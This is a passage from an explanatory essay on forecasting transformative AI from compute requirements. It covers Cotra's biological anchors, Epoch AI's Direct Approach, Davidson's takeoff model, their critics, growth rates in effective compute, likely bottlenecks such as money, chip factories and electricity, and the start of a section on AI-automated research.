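| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 20% |
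| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are too low | – | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied this by a thousand because AI systems already needed far more data than a person sees, and because babies are born with some abilities that evolved before them. The resulting 10^27 FLOP still seemed too low to her, because companies could nearly have afforded such a run in 2020, and if it were enough, one of them should already have built something immensely profitable. She gave no probability to anything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest run of 2019, and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27 FLOP. That moved the median to 10^28 FLOP.

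The evolution anchor covers the time since the first nervous systems appeared, about 600 million years (roughly 10^16 seconds) ago. Cotra assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at any moment and that each performed about 10^4 FLOP per second, about as much as a tiny worm called a nematode. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

Her genome anchor assumes that researchers could describe a mind as compactly as DNA does, in 750 million weights. She doubted this because such a model would have to perform millions of FLOP per weight, far outside the usual range. The assumption would also mean that about $2 million of computing could have trained a program to learn new video games as quickly as a person does, and nobody had managed it. She estimated that training an ordinary network to do this would cost $200 million, which would make that failure unsurprising.

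The anchors below the medium horizon have 30% of the weight and everything above it has 40%, so the median of the combined distribution is around 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP. Combining this distribution with forecasts of what developers could afford gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

### An estimate from imitation

The Direct Approach, from Epoch AI, bases its estimate on how well a language model imitates human writing instead of on the brain. The lower a model's prediction error, the harder it is to tell its writing from the human writing it learned from. Epoch's researchers ask how low the error must be for a judge to be unable to tell that a model wrote a text as long as a scientific paper. They then use a scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach that error.

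A model that could pass this test could presumably do the intellectual work behind the paper. But a system might do the same work adequately without imitating people so closely, and that should take less compute. The result is therefore what Epoch AI calls a soft upper bound.

The calculation depends on how much evidence each token gives the judge. Let δ be the model's error above the minimum that no model can go below. A perfect judge who starts with no opinion needs about ln(9)/δ tokens to become 90% sure that a model wrote the text. A human judge needs s times as many:

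n ≈ s × ln(9) / δ

Epoch AI's median for s is 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. These estimates draw on a poll of its staff. Epoch AI calls s perhaps the most subjective input in its model, because it had no reliable data on how quickly trained people can spot a language model's writing.

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla, a text of 10,000 tokens, for example, requires about 2 × 10^32 FLOP if s is 53. The requirement rises to about 10^37 if s is 10, because a sharper judge demands a better imitation, and falls to about 3 × 10^27 if s is 290. Nobody has measured s well, yet it can change the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. The length of the text matters just as much, since a text ten times longer requires about three million times more compute.

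The method avoids any comparison with biology, but it assumes the scaling law holds far beyond the training runs that established it. Epoch's researchers also made a correction much like Cotra's, lowering the probability of small compute requirements because training runs of around 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

### AI that helps to build AI

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, presented a model in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. He assumed that AGI would come from scaling and improving current methods, without a new paradigm. He defined AGI as AI that can "readily" perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably hand the task to AI after at most a year of adapting their work.

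Davidson set his compute requirement for AGI in much the same way as Cotra had, and his default was 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He also estimated the effective compute that weaker systems would need. In his central case, AI could do 1% of tasks with 10^30 FLOP, 20% with 10^32 and all of them with 10^36.

As AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, effective compute grows faster and later milestones arrive sooner. This feedback doesn't change how much compute is required. In a 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reports that the feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

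| Model | What the required compute would produce | Central figure (FLOP) | Algorithms assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | One model whose copies transform the world | About 10^34 to 10^35 | Those of 2020 |
| Direct Approach | A model whose long texts a judge can't tell from an expert's | A soft upper bound that depends on the judge | Those behind the scaling law |
| Davidson | AI that can readily do every cognitive task | 10^36 | Those of 2022 |

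The figures can't be compared directly. Algorithms improved between 2020 and 2022, so a FLOP in Davidson's estimate achieves more than one in Cotra's. At a threefold improvement each year, his 10^36 would be about 10^37 in her units. His AGI must also be able to do every cognitive task, whereas the AI in her estimate could transform the world even if it were bad at some of them.

### Do brains tell us anything about machines?

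Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue about biology-inspired timelines begins with Moravec and then attacks Cotra's method. He argues that evolution, a growing brain and a neural network in training use computation in such different ways that the amount one of them used is almost useless for estimating how much another needs. He notes that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year computers can draw 20 watts. In his view, how much computation a machine needs depends on how well its designers understand the problem, and a new idea can reduce it enormously.

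Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the biological anchors method, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defends it as a way to set limits on the date. This claim is more modest and easier to support. The evolution anchor gives a ceiling if people can do at least as well as blind natural selection, and the lifetime anchor suggests a floor.

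The floor and the ceiling are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, and neither is firm. A better design than the brain's could need less computation than the floor. The ceiling, the evolution anchor, counts only the computation inside nervous systems. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the creatures to compete in, which could be very large. Cotra herself gave a 10% chance that the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor.

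Alexander replies to Yudkowsky that progress since 2020 has come from larger data centres and from algorithms that achieve more with each FLOP, as Cotra had assumed. He finds only two changes in the trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra knew about, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024 with reasoning models. He considers the second change too small to be the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind.

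One critic of Alexander's review disagrees about the second. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times as much as its predecessor. Much of GPT-5's improvement therefore came from something Cotra's model did not track. A defender of Cotra answered that longer reasoning gives a large gain only once, because running the model soon costs more than hiring a person.

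The defender may be right about cost, but the critic's point is more relevant to how much compute transformative AI needs. If developers can make a model more capable by using more compute when it runs, no single amount of training compute corresponds to transformative AI. The success of scaling since 2020 supports Cotra's decision to measure progress in compute. It is much weaker support for using the brain to estimate how much compute is enough, because performance would have improved with scale whether the requirement was high or low.

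### A long report that depends on a few numbers

The blogger nostalgebraist objects that Cotra's model, for all its detail, depends on one assumption, that computing will keep getting cheaper. If it does, developers can eventually afford almost any amount of it, even the absurd amount needed to repeat evolution. Alexander answers that every forecast rests on background assumptions, such as no asteroid hitting the Earth first, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date from them.

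Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers, and had said she had studied this part least. This turned out to be the better criticism. Two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued that her model was overconfident because it used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

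Another critic has questioned whether so many rough guesses can produce a useful number. Quick estimates often work because errors in random directions partly cancel. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But the method fails when one of the guesses could be wrong by a factor of a million, as H could.

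Averaging the anchors doesn't fix this. Averaging reduces error when several methods give noisy measurements of the same thing, but Cotra's anchors are rival theories, and at most one or two can be roughly right. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the estimates. This suggests that averaging doesn't distort the result, but it also means that the other five anchors provide no evidence for the medium-horizon one.

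### What the report card found

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with newer measurements by Epoch AI. Alexander uses this work to explain what went wrong with both Davidson's forecast and Cotra's. By Alexander's figures, Davidson and Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and on the price of computing, but they assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured rate was about 3. That error accounts for a factor of 2.3 in the gap between expected and actual yearly growth, and everything else accounts for a factor of 1.3.

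Crox's own report gives a slightly different comparison, with 2.5-fold growth in Davidson's model and about 12-fold growth measured. Either way, the models greatly underestimated growth.

Cotra underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She started from the compute needed to match AlexNet, which had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years because researchers can optimise directly for a fixed test, and nobody had a test for transformative AI. Later research found that progress is up to ten times slower on easy tasks like AlexNet's, where people have already made the simple improvements, than on hard ones. Her caution made the error larger, but even the unadjusted rate would have been well below a 3-fold gain each year.

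Alexander then says that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch's numbers. Crox's report shows that he also had to lower the compute requirement, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, to get that date.

| Inputs that Crox changed | Date for full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Growth in computing and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

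His headline date of about 2030 is the average of a central scenario, a faster one and a slower one. The lower requirement alone brings the date forward by eight years, and the corrected growth rates bring it forward by five to six. Alexander's explanation that algorithmic progress was "where all the action was" therefore leaves out the larger change, the lower requirement.

Crox based the new requirement on present-day AI instead of the brain. He judged that the best systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and estimated that they had used about 10^27 effective FLOP. On Davidson's scale, a system at that level is about 5.3 orders of magnitude short of full automation, which puts the requirement at 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP.

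This is arguably a better starting point, because people can observe what present systems do. But Crox based the 2.5% on indirect evidence (RE-Bench scores, interviews with researchers and a guess about what laboratories would pay for AI tools), and he thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. The width of Davidson's scale is also uncertain. In Crox's slower scenario, AI could automate 1% of research in 2024 and the scale spans eight orders of magnitude instead of six, so the requirement rises to 10^35.

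His faster scenario, which assumed 10% and a scale of 4.5 orders of magnitude, had AI able to automate every task by the end of 2026. It is one of the few parts of this work that events have already tested, and it was clearly too fast, since OpenAI still described people as central to AI development in November 2026.

### Can the right date rescue the requirement?

Alexander takes comfort from the revised date because it "matches the current vibes". He argues that with one or two inputs corrected, a forecast from 2020 would have looked remarkably prescient six years later. A critic replies that a forecast should be judged by its final answer. In the critic's view, Cotra's long and careful report gave a date decades too late, while Yudkowsky's dialogue, which contained no calculation, was right to expect AGI sooner. The critic adds that a longer report can't make up for not understanding what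 produces intelligence, and that an anchor based mostly on computation in worms' nervous systems should have been a warning.

No transformative AI had arrived by the end of 2026, so nobody can yet say that 2050 was wrong, though both sides write as if the date of AGI were known. But Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, a measured quantity, has failed. She also gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, so her model did not rule out an early arrival. The critic's objection to the anchors is stronger, since a method that can justify anything from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP is not very informative.

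A correct date would not show that the estimated requirement was correct, because an error in the growth rate can offset an error in the requirement. Suppose the largest training run in 2020 used 10^24 FLOP. A forecaster who expects a requirement of 10^34 FLOP and tenfold annual growth in effective compute would predict 2030. If the true requirement is 10^32 FLOP and effective compute grows only 6.3-fold a year, the date is still 2030, even though the forecaster's requirement was a hundred times too high.

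Agreement with current forecasts is weaker evidence than a correct date would be, since those forecasts could be wrong too. They are also not independent, because Crox chose his requirement after seeing what AI could do in 2024, and other forecasters shortened their timelines after seeing the same systems.

The systems of 2024 provide some direct evidence about the anchors. Crox's figure for them is 10^27 effective FLOP, measured relative to the algorithms of 2022. If algorithms improve threefold each year, that is equivalent to about 10^28 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, which is the median of the lifetime anchor. Those systems did not transform the world, so the lower half of that anchor's range now looks very unlikely. If effective compute has kept growing about tenfold a year, the best systems of 2026 are near 10^30 FLOP, and at that rate the best systems will pass the short-horizon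 anchor's median of 10^31 in about 2027.

METR's results make the short-horizon anchor more plausible. Developers trained today's models mainly by giving them feedback after every token, and later on tasks with checkable answers, yet these models can now finish work that takes a person many hours. So skills learned with fast feedback have carried over to long tasks better than Cotra feared. Alexander argues instead that the "seconds" anchor must be too low, since models can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours. That may not follow, because METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's H is how long a model in training must wait for useful feedback.

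Even the arrival of transformative AI would give only an upper bound on the compute it requires, because a better-designed system might have needed a hundredth of what its developers used.

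## How does a compute requirement become a date?

A forecaster who has a compute requirement needs one more number to get a date, the rate at which effective compute will grow. The rest is division. If the best systems so far have used C effective FLOP, transformative AI needs R, and effective compute multiplies by g each year, then

years to wait = log₁₀(R / C) / log₁₀(g)

The first logarithm is the gap in orders of magnitude, and the second is the number of orders that developers add each year.

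In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, twelve orders of magnitude less than Cotra's requirement. The table applies the formula to that gap at three growth rates. The two slower rates come from different accounts of what the early forecasts assumed, and the fastest is the rate Epoch AI later measured.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude added a year | Wait for twelve orders | Date, counting from 2020 | Shift from an error of three orders in the requirement |
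|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 30.2 years | About 2050 | 7.5 years |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 21.6 years | About 2042 | 5.4 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 11.7 years | About 2032 | 2.9 years |

The 2.5-fold rate from Crox's report reproduces Cotra's median of about 2050, while Alexander's figure of 3.6 does not. Cotra's growth rate changed from decade to decade, so a single number can only approximate it, but 2.5 looks closer.

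Under the formula, the choice among Cotra's time-horizon anchors affects the date about as much as the error in the growth rate does, although Alexander also argues that on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude this choice hardly matters compared with algorithmic progress. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders apart, which shifts the date by 6.8 years if growth is 10.7-fold a year and by 12.6 years if it is 3.6-fold. Correcting the growth rate from 3.6 to 10.7 shifts the date by 9.9 years.

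The growth rate has less effect on the date as the compute gap shrinks. With two orders of magnitude left, the same two growth rates give waits of 3.6 and 1.9 years, a difference of less than two years. An error of three orders of magnitude in the requirement still moves the date by three to five years. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI is close should therefore worry less about the growth rate and more about how much compute is enough.

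The compute requirement and the compute of current systems also have to be in the same units. If the best systems of 2026 are near 10^30 effective FLOP, measured with 2020 algorithms, and algorithms became three times as efficient in each of the six years since, developers actually used about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is 5 orders of magnitude above the effective figure and 7.9 above the actual one. Using the actual figure by mistake would add nearly three years to the forecast at 10.7-fold annual growth.

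### Adding random variation

The formula assumes that effective compute grows by the same factor every year. In practice growth varies, because a chip factory may open late or a laboratory may find an unusually good training method. A simple model of this variation treats the logarithm of effective compute as a random walk with drift. Effective compute grows by an average of m orders of magnitude a year, and the yearly growth has a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude.

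Pärna (2011), in *Inverse Gaussian Distribution*, gives the distribution of the time that such a process takes to climb a distance d. Its mean is d/m, the same as in the simple formula, and a second number, its shape, is d²/s². A reference page also titled *Inverse Gaussian Distribution* gives the variance as the cube of the mean divided by the shape, so

variance = (d/m)³ / (d²/s²) = d × s² / m³

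Suppose effective compute is six orders of magnitude below the requirement and grows by an average of one order a year, with a standard deviation, s, of half an order in annual growth. The expected wait is then six years, with a standard deviation of 1.2 years, and there is an 80% chance that effective compute reaches the requirement between about 4.5 and 7.6 years from now. An error of three orders in the requirement would change the expected wait by three years.

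A forecaster who is unsure of both the size of the gap and how fast it will close can add the variances. If the uncertainty about the gap has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the total variance is 1.5 + 9 = 10.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.2 years. Knowing the growth rate exactly and foreseeing every factory delay and unexpected advance would reduce that only to 3.0 years. Most of the uncertainty about the date in this example comes from not knowing the requirement.

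### What other technologies suggest

Nobody knows the growth rate exactly either. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how much this matters using the past costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. For each technology, they chose past dates, estimated the trend from the five yearly changes before each date, and forecast the cost up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

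They used a random walk because shocks to a technology tend to last. If solar panels have a bad year, the next year's improvement starts from the disappointing price, and the price doesn't jump back to the old trend line. Errors therefore accumulate. For a forecast t years ahead from n yearly changes, their formula is

expected squared error = K² × (n − 1)/(n − 3) × (t + t²/n)

K is the estimated volatility and has the same role as s above. In the last bracket, t comes from the accumulating shocks, and t²/n comes from error in the estimated average growth rate. The t²/n term is the larger of the two when the forecast extends further ahead than the record extends back. The fraction in the middle accounts for the error in estimating volatility from a short record.

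With K at half an order of magnitude and t at six years, a forecaster with unlimited data would typically be wrong by 1.2 orders. With only ten years of data, the typical error rises to 1.8 orders, and with five years it rises to 2.6. If growth is one order a year, each order of error moves the forecast date by about a year. Measurements of algorithmic progress in language models cover a short period, so errors in the estimated growth rate could move the date by close to the three years in the earlier example.

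Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster tend to improve less steadily. The cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year with a volatility of 0.24 (in natural logarithms), while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57% a year with a volatility of 0.83. If their fitted line held for something that grows tenfold a year, s would be about 0.77 orders, and the standard deviation in the six-order example would rise from 1.2 years to 1.9. But nothing in their data improved nearly that fast, so this is a guess.

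Their main result is that some technologies changed course abruptly, but not often or sharply enough to make it useless to forecast by extending trends. For example, they estimated only about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The study behind this result started with 66 technologies but excluded 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar panels both appeared in the late 1950s. Solar panels then became more than 2,000 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. For several decades, American experts forecast nuclear costs at about a third of the actual figure. A forecaster in 1958 could not have known which of the two would get cheaper and so qualify for the sample. AI developers already have a record of rapid improvement,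 so this objection is weaker for the next few years of compute growth than for a new method with no record.

Farmer and Lafond also used their model to estimate when one technology would become cheaper than another. They could do this because both prices are observable. A forecaster of transformative AI has data on only one of the two quantities, since nobody has observed the compute requirement.

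Some forecasters hope to predict progress better by tying it to effort instead of time. Wright's law relates a product's cost to the total number of units ever made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts from a trend over time. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is some evidence that changing methods won't help much, but it isn't a strong test, because the two methods make almost the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate. Their forecasts diverge when growth in production changes, which may soon happen to AI computing.

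### How fast the inputs are growing

The non-profit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, updated its review of AI forecasts in October 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* divides the past growth of training compute into three parts. Spending on training grew 2.5-fold a year, chips became 1.3 times as powerful, and better adaptation of chips to AI work gave another factor of 1.3:

2.5 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 4.2

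Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the computing power used in the largest language-model training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, but it has little data on secretive laboratories' models after early 2025. It has better evidence on the total computing power that OpenAI uses. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Newer chips do more work per watt, so computing power grew faster, from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip), or about fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

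More recent figures show little sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI reported on its *Publications* page in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The amount of compute a budget buys depends on prices. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a laboratory that triples its budget in a year would normally get 3.9 times as much compute. But in 2026, demand was so strong that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%. At that price, a tripled budget buys only 2.3 times as many hours on the same chips. A forecast that assumes steadily falling prices can therefore overestimate how much compute laboratories will get when demand is high.

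Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more than those of hardware growth. Cotra considered several when she chose her slow rate. The table converts these and two later estimates into years per order of magnitude, assuming that training compute grows fourfold a year.

| What researchers measured | Time for the compute needed to halve | Gain per year | Years per order of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
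| Slowest of six older fields, in a summary that Cotra used | 36 months | 1.3-fold | 1.4 |
| Image classifiers matching AlexNet | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Software for optimisation problems, 1996–2017 (running time) | 13 months | 1.9-fold | 1.1 |
| Language models, in Shah and colleagues | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 0.95 |
| A wide range of models, in 80,000 Hours | About 7 months | 3.2-fold | 0.9 |

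For a gap of six orders of magnitude, the first row gives a wait of 8.5 years and the last gives 5.4. The estimates concern different tasks, so they can all be correct, but it is hard to choose the one that applies to transformative AI. Language models are the closest match, which favours the faster rates. But a new model can match an older one's score with far less compute and still be no closer to an ability that neither has.

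A single number may also be too simple a measure of algorithmic progress. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI and the economy affect each other, multiplies compute by one measure of algorithmic efficiency. Its documentation lists this as a limitation, because an improvement may help large models more than small ones. If so, part of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs, and would slow when their growth slowed.

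### What could slow growth down

The AI laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's total, which can continue only until they use most of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they have 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

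Total compute depends first on money. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. To keep total compute growing fourfold a year while chips become 30% more cost-effective annually, buyers would have to raise their spending about threefold a year (4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $3 trillion in 2028, $9 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, which is roughly a quarter of today's world output. Revenue from leading AI models was about $100 billion a year in October 2026 and had at least tripled annually for over four years. 80,000 Hours calculates that at such a rate it would reach about $10 trillion around 2030, which would still cover only about a third of the spending required. Fourfold growth should therefore end by about 2030 for lack of money alone, unless AI has transformed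 the economy by then.

Slower growth in spending would not stop progress. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, that still allows roughly 2.2-fold annual growth in compute. Even flat spending would add a lot of compute for a few years. Suppose the world's stock of chips has just tripled, spending then stays flat and no chips wear out. The stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, because each year's purchases are large relative to the existing stock.

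Chip factories may be a tighter limit than money. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. Its most advanced production lines used to make chips mostly for phone makers, so AI companies could grow quickly by taking over that capacity. AI chips now use about half of it. Once they fill the rest, output can rise only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% more chip production a year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year.

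That figure is a pessimistic case more than a prediction. TSMC invested only $150 billion in the past five years, so customers with trillions of dollars in revenue could pay for a much larger expansion. They would still have to wait, because a factory takes years to build and ASML's suppliers would have to expand too.

Fast memory is another possible limit. A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can do arithmetic with them, so processors without enough memory would sit idle much of the time. Evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest this problem was getting worse for chips already on sale. By Epoch AI's index of how well hardware runs AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for simple arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. But the index describes the chips that companies managed to buy, so it gives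 little indication of whether memory makers can supply enough memory for several times as many.

Electricity looks easier to buy, but new supply is slow to build. At the current level of sales, AI chips would use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would take that to 40%. Power is a small part of the cost of running a model, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price for it. It would be harder to solve planning disputes or a shortage of electricians with money.

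Data is a smaller worry in mathematics and programming now that reasoning models learn from their own correct answers. For other work, the scarce input may be time. If it takes a year to find out whether a business plan worked, a laboratory can test thousands of plans at once but still has to wait a year for the first result, however many chips it has. *GATE* includes energy limits and the extra cost of expanding quickly, but it leaves out the supply of data, so its projections can't include this kind of delay.

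The supply of researchers is also a limit, because algorithmic progress needs them as well as compute, and each discovery tends to make the next one harder. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. A workforce that doubles every one to three years soon uses up the available talent, and 80,000 Hours expects this growth to slow in the early 2030s unless AI can do the researchers' work by then.

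### What a slowdown does to the forecast

These limits differ in when they would take effect and how severe they would be. The table shows how long it would take to gain one order of magnitude in several cases. The reduced rates of algorithmic progress in the last two rows are invented.

| Case | Growth in compute | Algorithmic gain | Growth in effective compute | Years per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
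| Recent trend continues | 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 0.9 |
| Laboratories grow only as fast as world spending allows | 2.2-fold | 3-fold | 6.6-fold | 1.2 |
| Lithography machines limit chip supply | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic progress slows as well | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 |
| Algorithmic progress slows further | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.8 |

In the threefold case, each order of magnitude takes 2.1 years instead of about one. This case is plausible because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth. 80,000 Hours estimates that progress which used to take two years would take three to five if only compute slowed, and five to seven if the growth of the research workforce also slowed sharply. The table gives similar figures. Two years at the recent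 rate add 2.2 orders of magnitude, which would take 3.3 years in the third case, 4.5 in the fourth and 6.1 in the fifth.

To see the effect on a whole forecast, suppose that at the end of 2026 someone knows only that transformative AI needs between zero and ten more orders of magnitude of compute, and gives each order a 10% chance. Effective compute grows tenfold a year, but in one scenario growth slows to threefold a year after 2030.

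| By the end of | Chance with steady growth | Chance with a slowdown after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 20% |
| 2030 | 40% | 40% |
| 2032 | 60% | 50% |
| 2035 | 90% | 64% |
| 2040 | 100% | 88% |

With steady growth, developers try a new order of magnitude of compute every year, and each year has a 10% chance of being the one in which transformative AI arrives. After the slowdown, each order of magnitude takes 2.1 years, so the yearly chance falls to 4.8%. Both columns are the same up to 2030, so the slowdown doesn't make an early arrival any likelier. It does make arrival less likely in each year after 2030 than in each year before. The slowdown delays the late end of the forecast much more than the middle. The median moves by about a year, from the end of 2031 to early 2033, but the date by which the chance reaches 90% moves by more than five years, from the end of 2035 to the middle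 of 2041.

Assuming no major pause, 80,000 Hours gives roughly 40% to transformative systems arriving within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that ends before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the first period ends with 2029, the probability of arrival falls from about 13 percentage points a year before the slowdown to 5 points a year after it. The author says these figures can easily move by 25 points from one day to the next.

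This pattern also affects how people should react if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030. With steady growth, the forecaster in the example would then give it a 17% chance of arriving in the following year (10 of the remaining 60 percentage points), compared with 8% with the slowdown. A missed date would therefore be a reason to expect a long wait, not just a delay of a year or two.

The argument assumes that transformative AI will arrive once compute reaches some level. If it needs a new idea, a slowdown in growth may matter less, because laboratories would still have far more chips and researchers in 2032 than in 2026. If each experiment has some fixed chance of turning up the missing idea, the yearly chance would be higher in 2032, because researchers would run more experiments. 80,000 Hours expects discoveries to be most likely while resources are growing fastest. That follows if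 ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but not if the missing idea is as hard to find in 2032 as it is today.

### When the largest training run stops being the measure

Everything so far treats compute as a single quantity used to train one model. Cotra could reasonably do this in 2020, when developers used most of a model's training compute to teach it to predict text. Laboratories now also use compute for reinforcement learning, experiments, and running finished models for customers and their own staff.

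For some years the largest training runs grew faster than the industry's total compute because laboratories gave them a growing share of it. 80,000 Hours estimates that training runs grew about fourfold a year and the total threefold. If a run starts with a tenth of the available compute, these rates can continue for at most eight years before the run uses everything, and there would be none left for customers long before then. Some of the past growth also came from training for longer. That has a limit too, because a laboratory that trains one model for years will finish after its rivals have released newer ones.

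Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and uses most of it now, so laboratories can no longer expand it much faster than they expand total training compute. This also makes effective compute harder to calculate, because the scaling laws for predicting text don't show how the effect of a FLOP used on text compares with that of a FLOP used on practising mathematics. Two models trained with the same total compute can have quite different abilities, depending on how their developers divided it between text prediction and reinforcement learning.

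A hypothetical laboratory shows how tracking only the largest training run can mislead. In its first year it uses 100 units of compute, with 20 going to its largest training run, 30 to experiments and 50 to running models. The next year it uses 400 units, with 40, 160 and 200 going to the same three activities. Compute for the largest run has doubled, a rise of 0.3 orders of magnitude, while total compute has quadrupled, a rise of 0.6 orders, and compute for experiments has grown more than fivefold. If those experiments lead to better algorithms, the benefit will appear later as algorithmic progress, which a forecaster who had ignored the experiments would not have expected.

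Adding all the compute together would also be a mistake, because its different uses don't substitute for one another at a fixed rate. Twice as many copies of a model can serve twice as many customers and still be unable to solve harder problems. *GATE* therefore tracks the compute for training and the compute for running models separately, and uses both to calculate which tasks AI can do and how much of each. The requirement is then a range of combinations, from a very large training run with modest compute for running the model to a smaller training run with an enormous amount of compute for each answer.

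Epoch AI estimated in 2023, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, that extra computation at the time of use can sometimes make up for about two orders of magnitude of training compute. At the recent rate of growth, an increase of that size takes nearly two years. A company willing to pay enough could therefore have an ability about two years before it became affordable. OpenAI's models generated over 100 billion tokens to reach the solution the company claimed for one of the Millennium problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Few customers could pay for that much computation on an ordinary task.

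A compute forecast gives at least two dates, one for the first system that can do the work at any price and a later one for systems cheap enough to do it everywhere. Transformative AI usually needs the second, so the supply of chips for running models matters as much as the size of the largest training run. The date also depends on which measure of growth is used. A tenfold increase takes 2.4 years at the 2.6-fold annual growth in arithmetic capacity that Epoch AI reported in November, but only 1.5 years at the 4.6-fold annual growth in capacity to run agents.

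## Can automated research or deliberate pauses move the date?

The growth rates behind a forecast depend partly on what people do next. Laboratories can hand some of their research to AI, which would speed up algorithmic progress, or they can decide to slow down, and in 2026 the leading laboratories did some of both.

### The feedback loop

Laboratories use AI to look for better algorithms, which make the next AI more capable for the same compute. They then use that AI in the next round of research. I. J. Good concluded in 1965 that a machine far cleverer than people would design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" was bound to follow.

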